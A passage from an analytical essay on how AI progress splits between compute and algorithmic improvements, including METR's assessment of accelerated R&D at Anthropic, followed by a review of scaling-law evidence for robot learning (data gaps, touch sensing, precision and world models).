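If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new slope is steeper, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. With hypothetical slopes of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the gain grows as C^0.25, so a gain of 2 in a small experiment becomes a gain of 20 in a run that uses 10,000 times as much compute.

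Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that new designs shifted the scaling curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found the same for nearly everything developers have added to the transformer since it appeared. The switch from LSTMs to transformers did change the slope, so its benefit grows with scale. The benefit of switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also grows with scale, because the two rules recommend increasingly different model sizes as compute increases.

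Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the study treats as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes worth about the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

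This is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, though better data may account for part of the difference. Most of the gain came from two changes rather than a steady stream of discoveries, and the value of those changes kept rising because developers kept buying more compute. A developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of perhaps 20 from a decade of new methods, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law implies for hardware over the same period.

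The figure of 352 may be unreliable. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Kaplan's size exponent shows how misleading a slope measured on small models can be. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large-scale training, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at only 7.2, though their interval reaches 46. They also assume that the gain doesn't come from a steeper slope.

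Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han compared the gains from better model design with those from better data. They moved from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, and from the web pages GPT-2 mostly trained on to UltraFineWeb, a 2025 collection. The older collection had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages whose links Reddit users had upvoted. The newer one draws on the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model. Better data helped more than better design, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was unimportant.

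Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong term. It also warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold.

### Who gets credit for a method that needs scale?

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be worth a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Suppose somebody invents it when runs are small, and developers use it in large runs five years later. Most of the invention's value then depends on the extra compute, since it would otherwise have been only a 10% improvement, but the extra compute would also have achieved less without the invention.

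The measured gain from better methods depends on how much compute the compared models use. It is a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both measurements are correct.

Another of Davidson's invented examples illustrates the size of this overlap over a single year. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. The company then tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so at the 2025 scale the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5.

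Effective compute has grown tenfold in this example. On a logarithmic scale, tripling compute accounts for 48% of that growth, and better methods account for 40% when measured at the original amount of compute. The remaining 12% comes from combining the two, and no experiment can determine whether it belongs to compute or to methods.

The overlap can be far larger over a decade. With the invented slopes above, the value of a new method grows by half when compute grows fivefold, which takes about a year at the recent pace. After ten years at that pace, it has grown by a factor of 56. Scale dependence is therefore a serious problem for estimates like Ho and colleagues', but a smaller one for a company that compares this year's methods with last year's, as Davidson guesses AI companies do.

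Davidson considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed. Davidson thinks progress would be only a little slower than past estimates imply, because new methods could no longer gain value from growing training runs. Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of methods as well as their use, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

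The choice of baseline can determine whether methods appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the efficiency gap widens with scale. They show no improvement over time if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since they are twice as efficient at every scale. A quoted rate of algorithmic progress should therefore include its baseline.

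### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute, and the history of the company's efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes.

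METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Training compute may have kept growing and improving the models, but it didn't start growing faster, so it can't explain why the models began improving faster. For example, if larger runs and better methods each used to add 5 points a year to the index, and the total rises to 20 while larger runs still add 5, methods now add 15. Compute's share has dropped from a half to a quarter, although it adds as many points a year as before.

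The finding also weakens a rival explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's strong results in April, that Anthropic trained it with more compute than the trend would predict. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, considered this explanation and noted that the jump might then be temporary. But its guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos was roughly on the industry's long-term trend.

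METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would account for about 40% of current progress. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic still mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, they said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

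OpenAI gives AI less credit for the company's recent gains. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI says automation was only partly responsible for the steep fall in its pretraining loss. The two companies may differ in how much AI contributed, or they may attribute the same kind of progress differently. They are also explaining different measures, since OpenAI's claim is about a falling pretraining loss and the other company's is about a rising index.

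Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like, and its team disagreed on some points.

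Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, is also biased towards tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Neither problem affects the finding about training compute, which METR could read from Anthropic's records, so I trust that finding more than the estimate of AI's contribution.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

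Anthropic released similar evidence a month later. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable available when they came out. Many used far less, according to 机器之心. Some of the leading models of 2026 therefore used less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used the year before for Grok 4, a weaker model.

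The figure describes a single model's training. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish later confirmed it includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That makes the number more impressive, since Anthropic can't have moved the missing compute into a later stage. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who has published many estimates of training compute, replies in the same discussion that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, the disclosure is weak evidence about the best models, which may still have required larger runs.

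Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits the low training compute figures to rapid algorithmic progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish agrees that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic has a motive to publish low figures because it benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But McCandlish also wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

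The disclosure supports Hooker's older argument that the size of a training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic may still need a lot of compute, however. Kaplan considers it vital for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a finished model's compute total doesn't include the experiments.

### Reinforcement learning as another use of compute

Developers can use compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason longer, as well as for pretraining. Some people credit the progress since 2024 to better methods, because it came from a new kind of training, while OpenAI presented it as scaling. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning followed the same pattern as pretraining, with more compute bringing better performance. It had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor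 of ten, and still saw clear gains.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. However, reasoning models take more compute to run because they write more tokens for each answer. A model that writes ten times as many tokens needs roughly ten times the compute every time somebody uses it.

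Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured how often a model solves problems it didn't train on. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling training approaches, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with M at 1,000 units and B at 1.

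| Compute for reinforcement learning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 units adds 16 points, and the next tenfold increase adds only 3. On a chart that stops at 10,000 units, the curve could easily look straight.

Khatri and colleagues found that stable training recipes follow such curves closely enough for forecasting. They used the early part of one run to predict the rest, and the prediction stayed accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that many technical choices change only how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling, while others change the ceiling.

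This affects how to divide credit between compute and methods. If a new recipe raises the ceiling in the table from 60% to 70%, no amount of compute would let the old recipe match it. The compute-equivalent gain, which researchers use to compare compute with methods, is then infinite and no longer useful for the comparison. But the new recipe also needs compute to achieve anything.

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this kind of progress takes a great deal of compute. He infers from OpenAI's charts for o1 that raising the score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much reasoning per answer. The same improvement from reinforcement learning would have taken about 10,000 times as much training. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to a GPT generation would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

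Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute quickly at first because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the length of tasks AI can complete, forecast on these grounds that the recent fast improvement would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending on compute.

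The slowdown hasn't happened so far, at least at Anthropic. If backslashN is right about what the disclosure covers, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined for most of its 2026 models. Ord's estimate describes the returns to one early training recipe on one contest, and better recipes seem to have changed those returns. The estimate is still a good reason not to expect gains from simply running the same recipe for longer.

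### What a company spends beyond one training run

A large AI company has much more compute than it uses for any single model. An estimate published with *My picture of the present in AI* puts the largest companies at one to two gigawatts each in late 2025, including what they use to serve customers. By the same estimate, 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of maximum speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a gigawatt could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 0.6% of that total.

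The rest of the compute goes to customers, experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and, increasingly, AI systems that help with research. Much of what people call algorithmic progress is therefore a product of compute too. The same essay gives a guess that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress, and lists compute for experiments among its inputs, alongside researchers' labour. Comparing only finished training runs would credit that whole 60–80% to methods, while counting all the compute a company uses would credit part of it to scale.

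"Scale drives progress" can therefore mean two things. One is that models improve mainly because each training run is larger than the last. This describes the years up to GPT-4 fairly well, even if compute contributed partly by making the transformer more valuable, but it does not describe most of Anthropic's models in 2026. The other is that a company needs a large and growing supply of compute to keep finding and using better methods, which is consistent with all the evidence so far.

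But nobody has properly tested this broader claim. To test it, a leading company would have to hold its total compute constant for a year or two and see whether its methods kept improving. Gundlach and colleagues would expect a marked slowdown, and Davidson a slight one. Anthropic's spending on compute has instead been growing about fourfold a year, so we can't use its record to determine which of them is right.

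## Whether scaling laws hold in robotics

Language model developers can argue about compute and methods because they started with trillions of words that people had already written. Roboticists have no comparable supply of data. They usually train robots by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Each recording has to pair camera images with motor movements, and hardly anyone had a reason to make such recordings before people began training robots this way.

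According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and Nvidia, believe the approach behind chatbots will give humanoid robots the skill to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Other roboticists expect this to take much longer. Some think there is too little data, and others think it is the wrong kind.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, estimated the shortage of robot training data in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which takes both pictures and words as input. The largest robot dataset he knew of, which people had recorded by steering robots remotely,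 contained about one year of experience and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

The rate has risen, however. Ambi's own machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that it had trained on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Dyna Robotics has since used a million hours of video of people and robots, as Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboJEPA*. The table converts hours to years of 24-hour days.

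| Data | Length |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 100,000 years |
| Dyna Robotics, video of people and robots | 114 years |
| Generalist AI, real-world manipulation | 31 years |
| Ambi Robotics, package handling | 22 years |
| Largest remote-control dataset in Goldberg's editorial | 1 year |

If the largest collection grew tenfold every year, in five years it would go from one year of data to 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether such growth is affordable. The totals don't measure how varied the data are. Ambi's robots do a narrow job, so training a network on 22 years of their data would do little to help it fold towels.

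A more fundamental problem with the comparison is that nobody has shown that a robot needs 100,000 years of data, which is the amount developers happened to use for language and images. It might need far less, or more. A scaling law for robots would let researchers estimate the amount.

Goldberg accepts that Sutton's Bitter Lesson will hold in the long run and disputes only how soon. He advises putting robots to work on narrow jobs now, using conventional engineering where learning is not yet reliable, and collecting data while they work. The robots could then move on to related jobs, as Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them.

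### Missing touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, objects to the kind of data used to train them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure plan to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands. Human hands are full of sensors, and video doesn't record what they feel.

Remote control has similar gaps. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, as saying that the operator feels no force at the wrist, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and has no sense of touch. Holson guesses from published videos that the resulting robots are accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a T-shirt but not to fasten a button.

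Brooks also reads the history of machine learning differently from Sutton. Speech recognition improved enormously once networks learned directly from recordings, but engineers had first cut the sound into short frames and split it by frequency. They took much of this method from research on keeping telephone calls intelligible. Engineers are still struggling to record touch signals at all.

In a scaling law, a missing sense would appear as a higher irreducible loss. More video can bring a network trained only on video closer to the best performance that video allows, but not beyond it. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers within decades. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but experiments can test the claim about sensors.

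### Cheaper sources of data

Robot data most obviously fail the first of the three conditions that made text suitable for scaling, which is that data be plentiful and free. Companies have several ways to collect data more cheaply, but *Physical AI* finds that with each method, the cheaper the data, the less they resemble what the robot itself will see and do.

People can record demonstrations without a robot. In one project, three people carrying a handheld gripper collected 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. In another, an hour of recording with head-mounted cameras produced about 1,400 demonstrations, while an hour of controlling a robot remotely produced 135. Adding an hour of the human recordings improved the robot's performance more than adding an hour of robot data. However, the robot had a humanlike build and the same sensors as the people, so the result doesn't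 extend to all video of people.

Internet videos are plentiful but harder to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which may be much too low, since AI Snake Oil's figure of 150 billion minutes comes to about 285,000 years. The main problem is that software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from ordinary footage. The human video that has worked best was recorded specifically to train robots, so somebody had to pay for it.

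Each simulated demonstration costs almost nothing. Nvidia produced 780,000 of them in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human work. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but says it doesn't for robots that handle objects, where friction and tiny deformations matter and an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass.

The experiments in *Physical AI* suggest that simulated data can supplement real data but not replace it. Adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. In a study of robots pushing objects, it multiplied the success rate by between two and seven when real data were scarce, but the gains then levelled off unless the real data grew too. On four tasks with closely matched simulations, fewer than 1,600 simulated demonstrations worked as well as 200 real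 ones.

The most ambitious reply to the data gap is that robot models can learn most of what they need from other kinds of data. A vision-language model has already learned what a mug looks like and where people keep mugs, so robot data are needed only to teach movement. In the first training phase of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots in homes. The finished model could still control mobile robots in homes that were not in its training data.

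Astribot, another robotics company, built its Lumo-1 model on Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it further on about 407 billion tokens. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that Lumo-1 did better than π0.5 in Astribot's own tests, including those with unfamiliar objects. If this approach works, robots already have much of the 100,000 years of data.

### Variety and volume

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement of scaling on real robots, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. Most of the work concerned two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

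For each task they gathered demonstrations with 32 different objects, in 32 different environments, and in 32 environments that each had its own object. They then trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these and tested them only on objects or places that were new to the robot. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points without choosing which network they were scoring, and the team converted the total to a score S between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score followed

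1 − S = b·x^(−α)

where x is the number of objects, environments or pairs in the training data.

| What they varied | α, pouring water | Fall in shortfall from doubling | α, placing a mouse | Fall in shortfall from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 39% | 0.70 | 38% |
| Environments | 0.84 | 44% | 0.47 | 28% |
| Both together | 0.58 | 33% | 0.68 | 38% |

Repeating the same task in the same place helped much less. Scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations for each pair of environment and object (400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting 50 demonstrations and then moving to a new place with a new object.

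To test this advice on two further tasks, four people spent an afternoon recording towel folding and charger unplugging in 32 places. The resulting networks succeeded in 87.5% of towel-folding trials and 90% of unplugging trials in eight new places with new objects. A robot can therefore learn a simple task well enough to usually succeed in new places from about 1,600 demonstrations, far less data than the 100,000 years would suggest if taken literally.

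The exponents are much less certain than the general pattern. Each was fitted to six points, which were too few to estimate an irreducible error, so the researchers left it out. For placing the mouse, their formula predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had, but they did not test this. If the limits of the gripper or the cameras alone lower the score by 0.02, the robot can't reach 0.99 with any number of environments.

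The success rates are also imprecise, because each rests on 40 trials. A robot that succeeds in 36 of 40 has a measured rate of 90%, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Each network also learned only one task, so the study did not measure how performance scales with the variety of tasks, which may be what a general-purpose robot needs most.

Lin and colleagues found that enlarging the network helped only in the part that interprets camera images, where two successive increases in size raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements did not help, and the largest version scored slightly worse. The image network also had to be pretrained. It scored 0.90 when it had already learned from other pictures, but only 0.03 when it started from random numbers. This is direct evidence that robots can use knowledge learned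 from other data, at least for vision.

### Averages over unlike studies

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) looked for a more general answer by analysing 327 papers. About 13% of the papers tested more than one scale, often on several tasks. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate power law, with an irreducible error term, to each set of results that had at least three points. They then averaged the exponents between 0 and 1, which came from 87% of the curves.

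| Input | Number of curves | Mean exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 |

In the reported fits, power laws match the results far better than straight lines. But the power-law formula used has three adjustable constants, so it can often pass exactly through three points, and many of the studies had no more than that. In the median study, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest, and a good fit over such a short range is weak evidence for a power law.

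The average also combines studies that measured different things. A "success" may mean touching an object in one paper and putting it away in another, and the studies used different robots, networks and tests. If the error falls with an exponent of 0.1 on one task and 0.5 on another, a hundred times the data reduces the errors to 63% and 10% of their starting values, or 37% on average. The mean exponent of 0.3 would predict 25%, which matches neither task nor the average. The results are also selective, because researchers tend to report tasks on which their robots succeed, and Sartor and Thompson left out the curves that showed no improvement.

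The mean exponent for data was 0.389 for tasks familiar from training and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, so halving the error takes about 6 times the data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times for unfamiliar ones. These averages are based on only 15 and 27 curves, respectively, and the curves come from different papers. But the difference is consistent with the finding that extra demonstrations of the same thing don't help a robot much in new places.

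There is no good evidence that robot performance scales faster with compute than language model performance. Sartor and Thompson's most optimistic conclusion is that it scales notably faster, based for compute on comparing their mean exponent of 0.141 with Kaplan's 0.050. But their formula includes an irreducible error and Kaplan's does not. Pearce and Song's exponent for language, which allows for one, is 0.178, higher than the figure for robots. All the compute results for robots also come from a single paper. The best success rates in the robotics studies averaged only 67%.

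Controlled experiments support a more modest version of the general claim. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, finds the same types of power law as in language, both in networks that imitate recorded behaviour and in world models. But the coefficients depend heavily on the task, the network design and how the data is split into tokens.

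Sartor and Thompson report exponents for compute in robot learning that range from 0.03 to 0.31. With an exponent of 0.31, halving the error takes about 9 times the compute, and with 0.03 it takes about 10 billion times. A developer who knows only that robot learning follows a power law therefore knows very little about how much compute further progress will take.

### The price of a millimetre

Robots need to work accurately as well as in many places. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a robot needs to be accurate. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. They made each task harder in steps, for example by reducing the gap around the peg from 10 millimetres to 4.

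At each level of difficulty, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the task required more precision. The table shows the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow to halve the failure rate, calculated from these exponents. For stacking, the width is half the side of the block's base.

| Gap or half-width | Inserting a peg | Stacking blocks |
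|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2.6× | 14× |
| 7 mm | 3.3× | 76× |
| 6 mm | 4.1× | about 320× |
| 5 mm | 7× | about 550× |
| 4 mm | 38× | about 100,000× |

The exponents for stacking are so small that rounding alone could change the last figure severalfold. The trend is clear all the same. For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations N follows

log N = m/(P − c) + n

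where P is the tolerance, c is the finest tolerance the system can reach, and m and n are constants. Each time the distance to the limit halves, the first term doubles. If working 2 millimetres above the limit takes ten times as many demonstrations as a task with unlimited tolerance, then 1 millimetre takes a hundred times as many and half a millimetre takes ten thousand times as many. At the limit itself, no amount of data is enough.

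The limit depends on the equipment and the demonstrations, as further tests with the peg showed.

| Set-up | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less varied scenes | 1.00 mm |

The standard demonstrator, a computer program, paused at the hole to correct its aim and succeeded about 98% of the time at a 5-millimetre gap. A second program went straight in and succeeded only half the time. Surprisingly, the robot learned better from the second program's successes, because the first program's corrections made it ambiguous what to do next.

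These results give Brooks some support, because a better sensor moved a limit that extra data could not overcome, although the sensor was a camera and not artificial skin. The robot that trained on more varied scenes had a worse limit, so a company that wants a robot to work anywhere may have to accept less accuracy or collect much more data. But all the experiments were simulated, and nobody has yet checked the formula on a physical robot. Each point also came from a single training run, and the researchers extrapolated some of the demonstration counts.

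### Forecasting a robot world model

RoboJEPA, from Meta, comes closest to the tests that made scaling laws credible for language models. Zholus and colleagues trained world models of the JEPA type, which Yann LeCun advocates. A fixed network turns each camera image into a grid of numbers describing the scene, and the world model predicts the next grid from the earlier ones and the robot's movements. To plan, a search program tries many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

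The team combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. The formula that worked best was

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

This is a power law whose exponent changes steadily with compute C, so the curve bends on a log-log plot. With the constants fitted to real-robot data, the reducible error falls with an exponent of about 0.22 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.43 at 10²² FLOP.

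| Formula | Forecast error, real robot | Forecast error, simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Power law with a changing exponent | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law with one bend | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |

All three forecasts are accurate, since the prediction errors themselves are around 0.2. But the test is easier than it seems, for two reasons. First, Zholus and colleagues chose among formulas by comparing their forecasts for the two largest models, so those models can't fully test the law they were used to select. OpenAI, by contrast, made its forecast for GPT-4 before the result was known. Second, the fitted floor makes up more than nine-tenths of the largest models' error on real-robot data, which leaves little room for a forecast to be wrong.

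The high floor may be the more important finding. The models are close to saturation on the available data, which include only 6,692 hours with recorded movements, or about nine months. The longest training run used just under 10²³ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Robot world models have nearly exhausted the public data at a scale that language models passed years ago, much as Goldberg would expect.

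However, the fitted irreducible error fell when the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and on sharper images. The part that disappeared had come from the limits of the training recipe and dataset rather than from unpredictability in the world.

Models with lower prediction error were also better at control. In simulation, models learned to reach a position at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and to do so while holding an object at about three times that. They learned to get around an obstacle at between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²² FLOP. On a real arm, success generally rose with model size. The table includes π0.5 for context, although it followed written instructions while RoboJEPA worked from a picture of the goal.

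| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The scaling law accurately predicts the model's error, but a robot that completes 27% of its attempts is still far too unreliable to use in a warehouse.

### Lower error without a better robot

Better prediction also doesn't always lead to better control. Before the RoboJEPA models were trained to make longer predictions, their prediction error followed a smooth curve, but more compute was only loosely associated with better results on the obstacle task. A model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion on that task.

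Imitation learning has the same problem. Lin and colleagues found that the error in a network's predicted movements often did not match its performance on the real robot, and Xu and colleagues also decided against relying on that error. In an earlier study described in *Physical AI*, the version of a network with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often.

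A robot's average error, measured against a demonstrator's movements, can be a poor guide to whether it completes the task. An error of two millimetres is harmless while the arm crosses an empty table but causes failure at the edge of a hole, and the average gives both the same weight. A robot that goes left around a cup when the demonstrator went right has a large error but still completes the task. A small early mistake can also put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

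Generalist AI claims that its models' prediction error falls as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, up to its 270,000 hours. It also reports that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. If this is right, robot data at a large scale behave much like text. But these are the company's claims about prediction error on its own tasks, and they don't show how often a robot will succeed.

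*Physical AI* identifies three assumptions behind the standard calculation of how to divide compute between model size and data: every piece of data is equally informative, compute is the only cost, and a lower loss means a better model. All three are doubtful in robotics. A thousand recordings of one kitchen are more like one recording repeated many times than like recordings of a thousand kitchens. A count of FLOP leaves out operators' wages and wear on the robots. These experiments also show that the loss can fall without the robot getting any better.

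Tests of whether robots complete tasks are slower and more convincing. The Toyota Research Institute compared networks in trials where the evaluators did not know which one controlled the robot. A network pretrained on many tasks needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task as one trained from scratch. Without additional training on the new task, the pretrained network had mixed results.

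### Language models at the controls

Results from the autumn of 2026 strengthen the argument that robots can inherit knowledge. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a robot's cameras and control programs. The model received a few successful demonstrations of each task but no further training. It broke each task into steps, chose a tool for each step and checked the result before continuing. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% on a version with altered conditions.

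Separate programs calculated distances, avoided collisions and controlled the motors, so the system combines a very large language model with the kind of conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends. It avoids much of the data gap because no network has to learn every movement. Nie and colleagues also found that the language model could complete tasks without any demonstrations, but not reliably enough for them to keep what it had learned.

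*Physical AI* describes another experiment with GPT-6 Astra, called Agentic RSR. The model turned a video of a robot's workspace into a simulation, then developed a control program by running it in that simulation. Of 18 tasks on two robot arms, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those also succeeded on the real robots. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so these results suggest that gains from scale in language and images can carry over to robots. But both experiments relied on the same model, and in the second its behaviour varied from run to run. To show that scale is responsible, researchers would have to test a series of models that differ mainly in size and find that performance rises with size.

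How reliable a robot has to be depends on the consequences of a failure. A robot that packed one part a minute and succeeded 96% of the time would fail about every 25 minutes. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, but they are commercially useful because a person can step in. Many industrial and household jobs need a success rate above 99%, and a robot can become useful in many places long before it is that reliable in any of them. If the exponent that Lin and colleagues found for the mouse task continued to hold, cutting the remaining failures by 90% would take about 29 times as many environments, and cutting them by 99% would take nearly 850 times as many.

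### An experiment that could decide it

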